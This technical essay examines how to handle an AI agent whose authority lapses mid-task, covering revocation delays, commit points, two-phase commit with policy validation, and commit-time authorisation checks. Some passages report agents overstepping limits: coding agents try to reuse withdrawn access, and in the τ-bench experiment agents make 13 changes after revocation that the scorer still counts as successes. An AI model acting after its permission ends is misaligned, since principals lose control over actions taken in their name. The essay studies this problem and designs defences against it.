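# When an AI agent's authority ends mid-transaction: atomic steps, compensating actions and grace windows

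## How an agent's authority can end mid-task

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by calling other software. To arrange a trip, for example, it searches for flights, buys a ticket, books a room and writes an email, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. It acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation that wants the work done, under a *grant*, which permits stated actions and usually has an end time. It deals with *counterparties*, such as airlines, sellers and banks, which the principal does not control and which rely on the steps the agent has taken.

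An agent's grant of authority can end, or *lapse*, before the agent finishes a task with several steps. By then some steps have taken effect, others may be under way, and a hotel holding a room for the agent may have turned another guest away. The usual security rule is to refuse the agent's next request, but it offers much less guidance on earlier requests. The same problem arose in databases and banking decades before AI agents existed.

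Time-limited grants for agents already exist. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, a user who will be away at the time of purchase signs a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later signs a particular purchase within them. The specification recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because nobody knows beforehand how long an agent will need. A remote service may spend seconds or minutes on one request (Park and Siddique, 2026, *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*). The shorter the lifetime, the more likely the grant is to expire between two bookings.

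### Expiry and revocation

A grant can end by *expiry*, at a time written into it when it was issued. Any service that reads the grant can check that time against its own clock and refuse a late request, without being told that the grant has ended. The agent can also plan around the expiry time, for example by not starting a booking that usually takes five minutes when only two remain.

*Revocation* is a decision to end a grant early, so nobody can tell from the grant itself whether or when it will happen. News of it has to reach every *enforcing service*, which is a service that carries out an effect and can still refuse it (several papers call this a sink). *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message about it and receives an acknowledgement. The receiving system then stores the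 message, and every gateway, a checkpoint through which the agent's calls pass, installs the refusal. At the sixth stage, the forbidden effects have stopped.

In their main experiment, the researchers placed eight gateways behind two receivers and cut the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways did not receive it. In each of 30 rounds, the cut-off gateways let through 112 of 225 test calls, and all 112 changed a file or a database. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call. The researchers had assigned 112 calls to the cut-off gateways in advance, so the figure doesn't show how often such faults occur. Anyone watching only the first four stages could not have told the faulty case from the healthy one.

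A principal's decision to revoke an agent's authority takes effect later, possibly much later, at each service that has to act on it.

### The credential and the authority behind it

An agent shows a service that it may act by presenting a *credential*, commonly an access token, which is a piece of data that the service can check and that has its own end time. The token is only evidence of the agent's permission, though people often speak of it as the permission itself, and either can end before the other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a token may still be valid after the task is complete, or may expire partway through and force the agent to seek authorisation again.

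A token that stays valid after the principal's permission ends is the more dangerous case for the principal. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe several ways a valid token can accompany a purchase that the principal no longer permits. Another agent may have spent the whole allowance, an earlier attempt at the same purchase may have gone through, or the principal may have revoked the grant. A working draft by Park and Siddique, written for the body that sets the Internet's technical standards, would forbid services from treating a cryptographically valid request as proof of what the principal currently wants.

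*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the effect of leaving an agent's access in place after it is no longer needed. Coding agents received temporary access to extra files for one part of a job. A monitor withdrew that access when the part was finished, while a comparison system with identical grants left it in place. The monitor refused all ten attempts to reuse the old access, and the comparison system allowed all ten. Both systems completed the tasks equally well, so the leftover access didn't help the agents complete them. The tasks were small and controlled, and the result depends on someone having written down in advance when each part counts as finished.

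Conversely, a token can expire while the principal still wants the work done. Expiry does not by itself end the grant of authority, but a service that checks only the token will treat it as if it did. Refusing the agent at this point protects nobody and may leave the job half-finished, so some systems allow a grace window, a bounded period in which they still accept certain actions.

### The stages of a single step

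When an agent's authority lapses mid-task, what the lapse can still prevent depends on how far each step has got. A step such as a booking, a payment or a file change passes through five stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What a lapse can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The agent has chosen the step and sent nothing | The whole step |
| Sent | The request is on its way | The effect, if the enforcing service knows of the lapse and checks for it on arrival |
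| Accepted | The service has checked the request and taken it on | The effect, if the service checks again or acts on a cancellation in time |
| Committed | The effect has taken place, but the agent has no reply yet | Nothing in this step; perhaps a repeat of it |
| Acknowledged | The agent has the reply | Nothing in this step, though the agent now knows what exists |

The most important line is the *commit point*, which separates "accepted" from "committed". *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines it as the last point at which the system can withhold an effect. It need not coincide with anything the agent or the principal can see, because the service may pass it well before reporting success.

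Accepted requests cause much of the trouble, because the service has already checked the agent's permission and might not check again. Zhou and Zhang observe that revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted; the service carrying out the request has to cooperate to cancel it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, demonstrated this gap in Kafka, a system that stores streams of records across several servers. He paused a write request just after it passed the permission check and released it after every server in the group had applied the deletion of the permission. The request still went through. He concludes that authorisation has ended only when nobody can issue anything new under the grant and nothing already issued can still produce an effect that the application's rules reject.

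That standard lets harmless work finish, and it suits a principal who needs to be sure. It also asks a good deal of the enforcing service, which must keep track of requests it has approved and not yet completed. Park and Siddique settle for less. They require every protocol to define what revocation does to proposed, accepted, executing and completed tasks separately, and they leave the answers to each protocol. (Their "executing" falls between "accepted" and "committed" in the table.)

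Even with a check at the commit point, an agent whose request gets no reply cannot tell whether the request never arrived or has already taken effect. Zhou and Zhang discuss a purchase that times out like this. Revoking the grant blocks a second attempt, but it does not show whether the first one succeeded. They argue that, until the seller answers, the system should record the item as one the agent may already have bought.

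### Effects that wait, effects that cost, effects that stay

An agent can hold back some effects, for example by leaving an e-mail in draft or preparing a payment without releasing it. If its authority lapses at this stage, little harm is done. Once the agent passes the commit point by releasing the effect, someone may still be able to undo it at some loss. Cancelling a flight for a fee is an example of such a compensating action, a new action that offsets a completed one. Other effects, such as a message that its recipient has read, cannot be undone at all.

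Exact reversal is rarer than the word "undo" suggests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is acting can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An agent can't simply undo a hotel booking, because the hotel has to process the cancellation and has already set a room aside. The same is true of nearly anything an agent arranges with a counterparty. The only remaining option is compensation, and its cost depends on the counterparty's terms.

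Undoing an agent's actions can also cause new harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but also destroyed the other person's row.

The same authors classified 536 real tools that agents can call on a five-level scale of reversibility. They put 333 in the class that covers read-only tools, and 115 of the remaining 203 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts and may be unreliable. When one author reviewed a selection with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were less reversible. Any errors in the draft therefore probably make tools look more reversible than they are.

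An agent's own memory is much easier to rewind. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's instructions while it works, distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which nobody can fully rewind. This difference can mislead after a lapse, because an agent restored to an earlier point may have no record of a room that the hotel is still keeping for its principal.

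Whether compensation cures a violation is disputed. In Santos-Grueiro's model it does not, because the application's rules apply at every moment, so an effect that broke them remains a violation even if someone reverses it later. This may not matter to a traveller who gets a full refund, but it would matter to a patient whose file went to the wrong clinic.

### A half-arranged trip

An agent booking a trip is a realistic example that brings these distinctions together. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that Google's illustrations for AP2 included a traveller who sets a budget and lets an agent coordinate flights and hotels.

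A traveller gives an agent until 15:00:00 to arrange a trip. The agent books a flight for $420 at 14:57 and a hotel for $310 at 14:59. At 14:59:58 it sends a car-hire firm a $140 booking request. When the agent's authority expires, the firm has not replied and the agent has not sent the confirmation e-mail. One second later, the four parties see the situation as follows.

| Party | What it believes at 15:00:01 | What it does not know |
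|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent's permission is over, so it can spend nothing more | How far the agent got, since no confirmation has arrived |
| Airline | It has sold a seat for $420 | That the permission has ended and the trip is incomplete |
| Hotel | It has a guest for a $310 room, now off sale | The same |
| Car-hire firm | Nothing, if the request never arrived; otherwise that it has a $140 request to answer, or a new customer | That the agent has seen no reply and no longer has permission |

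The airline and the hotel are right in what they believe, but the principal may be wrong, because the car-hire firm could accept the request at 15:00:02 and charge for it. Of the five stages, the flight and the hotel are at acknowledged, and the e-mail is only planned. The car request could be sent, accepted or committed, and the agent cannot tell which. The principal has spent at least $730 and possibly $870.

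### Stop, finish or undo

The agent can respond in three broad ways. It can *stop at once*, sending no e-mail and making no enquiry about the car. This respects the end time exactly, but leaves the principal with a flight and a room, without knowing whether they have a car. It can *finish*, by waiting for the car-hire firm's answer and sending the confirmation. The principal then probably gets the trip they asked for, but the agent has acted after its permission ended. Or it can *undo*, by cancelling the flight and the hotel and paying any fees.

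A cancellation is itself an action, so at 15:00:05 the agent no longer has permission to cancel a room or book one. Unless the grant provided for cancellations in advance, someone else has to make them. Anyone cancelling a car would also need to find out first whether there is a booking.

The reason the authority ended also matters. If the grant simply expired, that is weak evidence that the traveller no longer wants to go, and finishing the booking may be best for them. If the traveller instead revoked the grant at 15:00:00 because the meeting was cancelled, the flight and the room would be a waste of money, and every further minute might raise the cost of cancelling them.

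Real designs combine these responses. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for large systems of agents in which, after a revocation, the system stops new work and cancels or contains actions in progress, depending on the kind of effect they have. The system also records what finished beforehand and what exposure remains. If the revocation takes longer than its declared limit, a person takes over. This order of work is reasonable, but it does not settle who pays for the remaining exposure.

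In every case, we should therefore ask who bears the loss and for how long. If the agent stops, the traveller is left with $730 of bookings until someone with authority completes or cancels the trip, and possibly another $140 until the car-hire firm answers. If the agent finishes, the traveller bears the risk of unwanted actions for as long as it keeps going. If someone cancels and the hotel charges no fee, the hotel bears the loss, because it has held a room since 14:59 and must now find another guest.

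## Two-phase commit when a user's access is revoked

The half-arranged trip would leave much less to sort out if the flight, room and car bookings had all taken effect together or not at all. Databases offer this guarantee for their own data. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a *transaction* as a change of state that is all or nothing, survives failures and leaves the data correct. This makes a transaction an atomic step, and no other user sees it half done.

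Applying all of a transaction's changes or none of them is routine on a single server. It is harder when the data sits on several, because one server may crash after another has made its share of the changes permanent. *Two-phase commit* solves this by having every server promise to commit before any of them does. But if the user's credential ends after a server has promised, and the common decision is to commit, the server must still make the change for someone who no longer has permission.

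### The protocol, message by message

*Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) traces two-phase commit to *Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) and to a 1976 report by Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis at Xerox. Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck (1986) give the fullest account of the protocol's log writes in *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System*, which describes an experimental IBM database.

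One process acts as the *coordinator* and the servers holding the data are *participants*. Each keeps a log that it reads after a crash. Some log writes are *forced*, meaning that the writer may not continue until the record has reached storage that survives a crash. A transaction then ends as follows:

1. The coordinator sends every participant a "prepare" message.
2. A participant that can commit forces a "prepare" record to its log, listing the locks it holds for making changes, and then votes yes. A participant that cannot commit forces an "abort" record, votes no, undoes its changes and releases its locks.
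3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator forces a "commit" record and sends "commit" to all. A single no makes it force an "abort" record instead.
4. Each prepared participant forces a record of the decision, acknowledges it and carries it out.
5. Once all the acknowledgements are in, the coordinator writes an unforced "end" record and can forget the transaction.

A successful transaction with *n* participants therefore takes 4*n* messages and 2*n* + 1 forced writes. With three participants, that is 12 messages and 7 forced writes.

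Each participant has to record its yes vote before sending it. If it sent the vote first and crashed before writing the record, it would restart with no record of the vote and undo its changes, while the other participants might commit theirs.

The commit point is the moment when the coordinator's "commit" record reaches safe storage. Until then, the coordinator can abort. A participant can abort only until it votes yes, after which, Mohan and colleagues write, it "cannot unilaterally commit or abort the transaction". Between that vote and the commit point, the server that holds the data and will carry out the effect can no longer refuse it, although the coordinator still can.

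### In doubt

A participant that has voted yes but not yet learned the decision is *in doubt*. Normally this lasts about as long as the coordinator takes to collect the votes and send its decision. If the coordinator crashes, it can last until the coordinator restarts.

Skeen gives an example with three sites. The third site has voted yes, and then both the coordinator and the second site crash. One of them may have aborted the transaction, or every site may have voted yes and the second site may have received and carried out the order to commit just before it crashed. The third site cannot tell which happened, so any choice it makes alone could leave the database inconsistent. It has to wait and keep its locks. If it released them, another user could buy the same stock before the order to commit arrived.

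Skeen proves exactly when a protocol avoids such waiting. For each state a site can be in, he takes the set of states that other sites could be in at the same moment. A protocol never blocks if and only if it meets two conditions:

- No state has both "committed" and "aborted" in its set.
- No state has "committed" in its set unless a site in that state can be sure that everyone has voted yes.

A two-phase participant waiting for the decision violates both conditions. Skeen adds a third phase. After collecting the yes votes, the coordinator notifies all participants that the vote was unanimous, and sends "commit" only after they have acknowledged the notice. If the coordinator then crashes, the surviving participants choose a replacement. If the replacement received the notice, it leads the others to commit. Otherwise it can safely abort, because no participant has committed yet.

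The extra round of messages adds substantial overhead. The method also assumes that the network never fails and that it reliably reports which sites have crashed, both strong assumptions for the Internet. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, instead replace the single coordinator with a group of 2*F* + 1, which can make progress as long as *F* + 1 are working. With three coordinators, the transaction still finishes if one fails.

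These designs shorten the wait after a crash. They do not help a server withdraw after the user's permission has ended, because every site must give up its right to abort alone before any site can commit (Skeen and Stonebraker, 1983, *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*).

### A credential revoked halfway through

Ordinary two-phase commit checks whether each server can make a change, but not whether the user is still allowed to make it. *Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a salesman called Bob. Bob proves to a customer database that he works for the company, covers a certain region and is currently in it. The database grants him access and issues a second credential for him to use with other servers. His employer then moves him to another region, revokes his credential for the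 old region and changes the access policy. When Bob presents the second credential to the inventory database, which has not yet received the new policy, it grants him access.

The inventory database relied on an outdated policy and an outdated fact about Bob. Iskander, Trainor and colleagues (2014) develop a way to detect both problems in *Balancing Performance, Accuracy, and Precision for Secure Cloud Transactions*. Their basic unit is a *proof of authorisation*, which records the query, the server, the policy the server applied, the time and the user's credentials. A proof is valid at a given time if the credentials satisfy the policy, have taken effect but not expired, and have not been revoked according to an online check with their issuer.

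All the proofs in a transaction make up its *view*. The researchers define two levels of agreement among policies set by the same administrator:

- *View consistency*: every server in the transaction used the same version of the policy, so ver(*P*ᵢ) = ver(*P*ⱼ) for every pair of servers.
- *Global consistency*: every server used the latest version that exists, so ver(*P*ᵢ) = ver(*P*) for every server, where *P* is the latest policy.

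If three servers all apply version 7 and the administrator issued version 8 a minute ago, the servers are view consistent but not globally consistent.

Both definitions concern the policy, so neither covers the case where an issuer revokes one user's credential and the policy stays the same. Servers detect the revocation only when they evaluate the user's proof again, so the timing of those evaluations matters a great deal. The researchers offer four schemes. With *deferred* proofs, servers do all the checking at the end. *Punctual* proofs add a check at each query. *Incremental punctual* proofs also require each new server to agree with the earlier ones on the policy version, and the transaction aborts if a newer version appears. With *continuous* proofs, a newer version leads to an update of the earlier servers instead of an abort, and their proofs are re-evaluated before each new query.

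The papers present these as increasingly strict. For a revoked credential the order is different, as the algorithms imply when the servers need only view consistency:

| Scheme | When servers evaluate proofs | Credential ends between two queries | Credential ends after the last query, before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | All at the vote | Transaction aborts at the vote | Transaction aborts at the vote |
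| Punctual | Each at its query, then all at the vote | Transaction aborts at the vote or earlier | Transaction aborts at the vote |
| Incremental punctual | Each once, at its query | Nobody notices, unless a later query needs the same credential | Nobody notices |
| Continuous | Each at its query, with all earlier ones | Transaction aborts at the next query | Nobody notices |

The last two schemes skip the final evaluation because the servers already agree on the policy version by then. This is reasonable if only policies change, but not if a user may have just lost access. Requiring global consistency adds a final comparison with the latest policy version. Even then, the servers do not recheck the credential under incremental punctual proofs, though they do under continuous proofs, at least in the 2011 design, which has them evaluate every proof again at the vote.

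### Adding validation to the vote

The checks use an algorithm called *two-phase validation*, or 2PV. The coordinator asks each server to evaluate its proofs under the newest policy that server has. Each server replies with true or false and the policy versions it used. If the versions agree, the coordinator aborts the transaction if any answer is false and continues it otherwise. If the versions differ, the coordinator tells the servers with older versions to update, re-evaluate their proofs and reply again.

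View consistency needs at most two such rounds. For global consistency, the coordinator compares the answers with the policy version on a master server. If it fetches the latest version from that server in every round, an administrator who repeatedly changes the policy could in theory keep the rounds going forever, though this should be rare in practice.

*Two-phase validation commit*, or 2PVC, adds policy validation to the voting phase of two-phase commit. Each vote carries a yes or no for the data, a true or false for the proofs, and the policy versions the server applied. The versions are needed because one server could vote yes under an old policy while another held a newer one that forbade the transaction. A server forces the versions to its log along with its vote, so the number of forced writes stays at 2*n* + 1.

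The number of messages does change. The 2011 paper gives the maximum for one attempt at a transaction with *n* servers and *u* queries. The figures below are for ten queries, each on its own server, under view consistency. Ordinary two-phase commit would need 40 messages and evaluate no proofs.

| Scheme | Messages | In the example | Proof evaluations | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 6*n* | 60 | 2*u* − 1 | 19 |
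| Punctual | 6*n* | 60 | 3*u* − 1 | 29 |
| Incremental punctual | 4*n* | 40 | *u* | 10 |
| Continuous | *u*(*u* + 1) + 4*n* | 150 | *u*(*u* + 1)/2 | 55 |

The deferred scheme needs at most 2*u* − 1 evaluations because at least one server already had the newest policy, so a second round never involves every query. Continuous proofs add a lot of overhead because the coordinator must go back to all the earlier servers for each new query.

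To measure the delays, Iskander and colleagues ran the schemes on 38 small computers in a laboratory, with simulated databases and policy engines. Short transactions had 8 to 15 operations on up to five servers, and long ones had 31 to 50 on up to 25. They ran 1,000 transactions for each combination of settings, on a fast local network and again with an added delay of 75 milliseconds to imitate a wide-area network.

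Deferred proofs with 2PVC took effectively the same time as two-phase commit with no authorisation checks. Punctual proofs were slightly slower, since each local check took 3 to 5 milliseconds. Continuous proofs were third fastest and slowed as policy changes became more frequent. Incremental punctual proofs were the slowest, although they send the fewest messages. The table counts the messages in a single attempt, whereas the timings include the time spent aborting after a policy change and rerunning the whole transaction.

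These results show that a final check adds little overhead. They don't measure how well it catches a revoked user, because the researchers assumed that every proof would evaluate to true. Only a disagreement between policy versions could abort a transaction, and no simulated user lost a credential.

The choice between deferred and punctual proofs depends on whether anyone sees the data before the transaction ends. The 2014 paper recommends punctual proofs for a university's event-booking system, where users read results partway through and decide what to do next. An AI agent works the same way, so punctual proofs suit it better too. With deferred proofs, an agent could read a customer's file without permission and fail the check only at the end. Aborting the transaction would restore the database, but the agent would already have read the file.

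### One second too late

An agent working for a retailer is recording an order for 40 lamps in one database and the matching reduction in stock in another. Both servers use punctual proofs with 2PVC, and the agent's credential expires at 15:00:00.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:59:58 | The coordinator asks both servers to prepare |
| 14:59:59 | Each server finds the credential valid, forces its log record and votes yes |
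| 15:00:00 | The credential expires; the coordinator has both votes and forces its "commit" record |
| 15:00:01 | The order to commit reaches the stock server, which removes the 40 lamps |

At 15:00:00 the stock server's own clock shows that the credential has ended. If the stock server undid its change at once and the orders server had already received "commit", the company would have accepted an order for 40 lamps that its stock records still showed as free to sell. The stock server can't determine whether the orders server has received "commit", so it has to keep the lamps locked until it can commit or roll back as the coordinator instructs.

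The coordinator could have stopped the transaction at any point before it forced its "commit" record, but under 2PVC it commits once the votes agree, without checking the credential again. It could easily reduce the risk of committing after the credential expires by reading its clock just before writing the record. Revocation is harder to catch, because even if the coordinator asks the issuer once more, the issuer might revoke the credential right after answering. More checks narrow this gap but don't close it. Even CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's design for checking authority inside the enforcing service at the moment of commit, allows the physical commit to finish just after expiry.

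The last validation therefore tells the retailer only that each server found the agent's proof valid when it evaluated it for the vote, and that the servers agreed on the policy. The agent may have lost permission by the time the coordinator decided or the lamps left the stock records.

A one-second delay would probably bother nobody, but suppose the coordinator crashes at 15:00:00 and comes back at 15:20. If it had already forced the "commit" record to its log, it finds the record and sends the commit order again, and the stock server removes the lamps twenty minutes after the credential expired. If it had not, it aborts the transaction; both outcomes are correct under the protocol.

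### Several agents, one budget

An agent's permission also often depends on a number that other agents are changing. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes *MasuGate*, a system that deals with this case. The paper's basic example is a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each request is within the limit when the system checks it, but if both go through, the team has spent 11. Ordinary database locks on the two accounts don't help, because the transfers conflict only through the shared budget. Peng and Wu call it *stale authorisation* when a system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed.

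They define a standard for avoiding it, *policy-state serializability*. The "policy state" is the facts the rules depend on, such as budgets, stock levels and approvals. When actions run at the same time, the result must be the same as if they had run one at a time in some order, with each allowed action satisfying the rules immediately before it took effect. Refused actions must have no effect, and if one action finished before another began, it must come first in that order.

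MasuGate meets the standard by keeping the check and the effect in one database transaction. When an agent asks for a transfer, the system works out which parts of the policy state the rules will read and the transfer will change. It locks those parts, applies the rules, makes the transfer and only then releases the locks. Another agent that needs the same budget waits until the locks are released and is then checked against the new total.

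In the shared-budget test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A mode that checked and then acted committed 79.4 on average over five runs, and one using Cedar, an existing policy engine, committed 80.8. MasuGate committed exactly 50 and refused 206. Two simpler methods, a single lock around every transfer and a rule written by hand into the database code, did the same, so correctness alone is no reason to prefer MasuGate. With 10 milliseconds of work inside each transfer, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers a second and the single lock 52.7, though the single lock was somewhat faster when there was no such work. Unlike the handwritten rule, MasuGate rarely requires changes to the code that moves the money when the rule changes.

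The same approach could handle revocation. If the database stored an agent's grant as part of the policy state, revoking it would need the same lock as using it, and every transfer would happen entirely before or entirely after the revocation. This would close the gap that 2PVC leaves. Peng and Wu's experiments varied budgets, stock and approvals but did not revoke grants, so this extends their argument beyond what they tested. It also works only if every change goes through MasuGate, so it would not protect against an administrator editing the grant directly in the database.

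MasuGate treats expiry more leniently. It applies time-based rules as of the moment it admits a request, so a transfer admitted at 14:59:59 may finish at 15:00:01. If the request has to wait for a person's approval, the system can apply the rules again at the current time before acting.

### Who waits for the decision

When a lapse or a crash leaves a transaction in doubt, the people most affected are often those who had no part in it. In the lamp example, a customer who wants one of the locked lamps at 15:05 has to wait until 15:20 because the coordinator of someone else's transaction crashed. Skeen and Stonebraker point out that the weakest component of a distributed system can thus limit access to data on perfectly reliable servers. They consider blocking unacceptable for many applications.

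Waiting for a person has a similar effect and is far more common than a crash. Peng and Wu tested a transfer that needed one second for approval, while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget were also running. The method chosen decided who paid for the delay:

- With one lock held throughout, the approval remained good, but none of the 16 unrelated transfers could finish until it came through.
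- With no lock and a fresh check at the end, all 16 went ahead. The competitor also went ahead and used up the budget, so the approved transfer failed.
- With a lock on that one budget, all 16 went ahead and the competitor waited about a second before being refused.
- With a reservation, which sets aside the amount needed, all 16 went ahead and the system refused the competitor immediately.

The reservation looks best here, since an early refusal lets the competitor look elsewhere. It suits things that come in amounts, such as money or stock. However, it performed worse under load. When 64 teams were competing, only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second window, which Peng and Wu attribute to queueing and database overhead in their prototype.

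### Why outsiders seldom offer a prepare phase

All of this works inside one organisation, or among a few that trust each other's coordinators. The trip in the previous section involves an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm, which are unlikely to let a stranger's agent hold them to a yes vote.

Part of the reason is technical. Peng and Wu note that many external services cannot take part in a database transaction, and that keeping one open while waiting for a network reply is often undesirable. The commercial reason is probably stronger. An airline that voted yes would have to keep the seat off sale until the agent's coordinator sent its decision, and could not release the seat on its own. The coordinator might be running on a laptop that its owner has just closed. A competitor could also request every seat on a flight and then stop responding. The airline would bear the cost of unsold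 seats so that the principal could have an all-or-nothing trip.

A shop faces the same problem with its goods. A mail service has a different problem, because two-phase commit assumes that a participant can do its work provisionally and undo it if the transaction aborts. A mail service cannot undo a delivery, and before delivery it cannot promise that the recipient's server will accept the message.

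An airline may instead offer a hold until, say, 18:00. This resembles a prepared vote, but the airline can release the seat at 18:00 without asking anyone, which is the difference that matters most to it. The agent therefore can't be sure that its first hold will last until it has obtained the final one.

Designers of agent systems have responded by keeping the prepare phase on the agent's side. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), a ledger marks each permitted use of a tool first as issued, then as prepared before the call goes out, and finally as committed when the tool returns a matching receipt. The principal can revoke a use through the ledger only while it is still marked as issued, much as a server in two-phase commit can withdraw only before it has voted yes. However, the outside service has not agreed in advance to carry out the call and may still refuse it.

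*Cordon* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It can roll back files and data under its own control, and it delays outside effects until it has checked the whole transaction against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy. Once it releases those effects, mistakes have to be handled through audit or compensation. An agent dealing with several independent firms therefore usually has to commit one booking at a time, as in a saga, where each step has its own compensating action.

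## A deployment approval withdrawn before release

An agent's authority can also lapse when it needs only one service to make a single change. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* uses a software deployment as its main example. An agent reads the owner's approval to deploy a program and prepares the request. The owner then revokes the agent's only approval, but nobody changes the program, the target machine or the deployment instructions. The deployment service confirms that these still match the request and installs the program, although the agent no longer has approval.

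A test that checks only results will count an action taken after approval was withdrawn as a success. Santos-Grueiro showed this with three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work: an address change, a return and a cancellation. He added a permission to each account and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Across five models, agents made 13 changes after the revocation. The official scorer checks only the database, so it gave full marks for all 13.

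### Why an earlier check is not enough

Many services already guard against changes that the sender of a request doesn't know about. The sender names the version of the record it last read, and the service refuses the request if the record has a newer version. On the web, the If-Match header does this. The check works well when two people edit the same file, but it doesn't detect a revoked approval, because the approval is a separate record, often in another service, and revoking it doesn't change the program's version number.

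Asking the approval service again just before sending the request does not fully solve the problem, because the owner can still revoke approval between the answer and the change. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race, and a last credential check in two-phase commit has the same weakness. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies such races in AI agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks and tests three measures: rewriting prompts, monitoring the data for changes and fusing separate tools into one. Together, they reduced the vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12% to 8%.

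Santos-Grueiro compared several checks using one service for approvals and another for support tickets. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed. He ran each combination 15 times, with the same result every time:

| Check | Owner revokes before the last check | Owner revokes after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Ticket version only (If-Match) | Change goes through | Change goes through |
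| Sender asks both services again | Refused | Change goes through |
| Separate recheck just before the change | Refused | Change goes through |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

Every method let the change through when the approval was still good, so none of them achieved its refusals by blocking everything.

LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause before a tool call until a person approves it, and the pause can be long. Once the person approves, LangChain makes the call without checking whether anything has changed during the pause. In 23 runs where an owner changed something during the pause, it applied all 28 waiting changes without authority. The model had no turn between the owner's change and the tool call, so it could not have prevented these unauthorized changes, however careful it was.

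Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested the timing of the check on 10,302 proposed actions, 4,403 of which became invalid between approval and execution. An early check alone let through all 4,403. A full check at the commit point let through none of them and kept all 5,899 valid actions. Partial checks at the commit point let through 61% of the invalid actions when they compared only the action, and 39% when they compared only the state and authority. Shu's generator produced the kinds of change that the full check was designed to catch, so the full check's perfect score is less informative than the early check's total failure.

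The service therefore has to check permission and make the change in one indivisible operation. MasuGate does this for budgets by doing both in one database transaction. This is harder for a deployment because the approval, the program and the state of the agent's work may all have different owners.

### The five kinds of evidence

*Commit-time authorisation* is Santos-Grueiro's rule for combining what these owners know. At the commit point, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact effect that the service is about to make. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

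| Evidence | What it has to establish | In the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact effect has done so, and the approval is still live | The owner has not revoked the approval |
| Premises | The outside facts behind the approval still hold | The approved file still has the same contents |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | The required review is complete |
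| Binding | The request matches what the grant covers | The request names the approved program and machine |
| Eligibility | The route that led to this request is still open | Nobody has cancelled the branch of work it came from |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The application's designers decide which of the others they need and which service to trust for each.

The formal version describes a situation *x* by the current state of the world and the effect *c* that the service is about to make. The effect includes its target, its operation and a fingerprint of its contents. A justification *J* holds a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and an eligibility claim *e*. It is valid when eight conditions hold together:

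Valid(*x*, *J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

The last five conditions test the five kinds of evidence. "Shape" means that *J* contains each required item exactly once. "Trusted" means that each item comes from a service that the policy trusts for that kind of evidence. "Coherent" means that every item names *J* as the justification it belongs to. If *C* is the set of justifications on offer, the service may make the change only when

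∃*J* ∈ *C*: Valid(*x*, *J*).

In the deployment, "Live" fails because the owner has revoked the grant, so the service refuses to deploy. If a second person had separately approved the same deployment and that approval still stood, the service would go ahead, because it needs only one complete justification.

### Approvals 3 and 4

"Coherent" may look like bookkeeping, but without it the service can piece together an approval that nobody gave. Santos-Grueiro's example concerns a ticket with two approvals:

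1. The ticket is at version 7, and its owner gives approval 3 for a change to its status.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8. Nobody revokes approval 3.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8, and later revokes it.

The agent now asks to change the status. A service that looks for a live grant and a current version separately will find both:

| | Approval 3 alone | Approval 4 alone | Grant from 3, version from 4 |
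|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grant live? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the version current? | No, it names version 7 | Yes, it names version 8 | Yes |
| Separate checks | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Commit-time authorisation | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose the edit added a note that the customer disputes a charge, and the agent wants to close the ticket. The owner agreed to close it before seeing the note, agreed again afterwards, and then decided to leave it open. Combining the two approvals would close it anyway. Checking for forged evidence wouldn't prevent this, because both items are genuine, signed and up to date.

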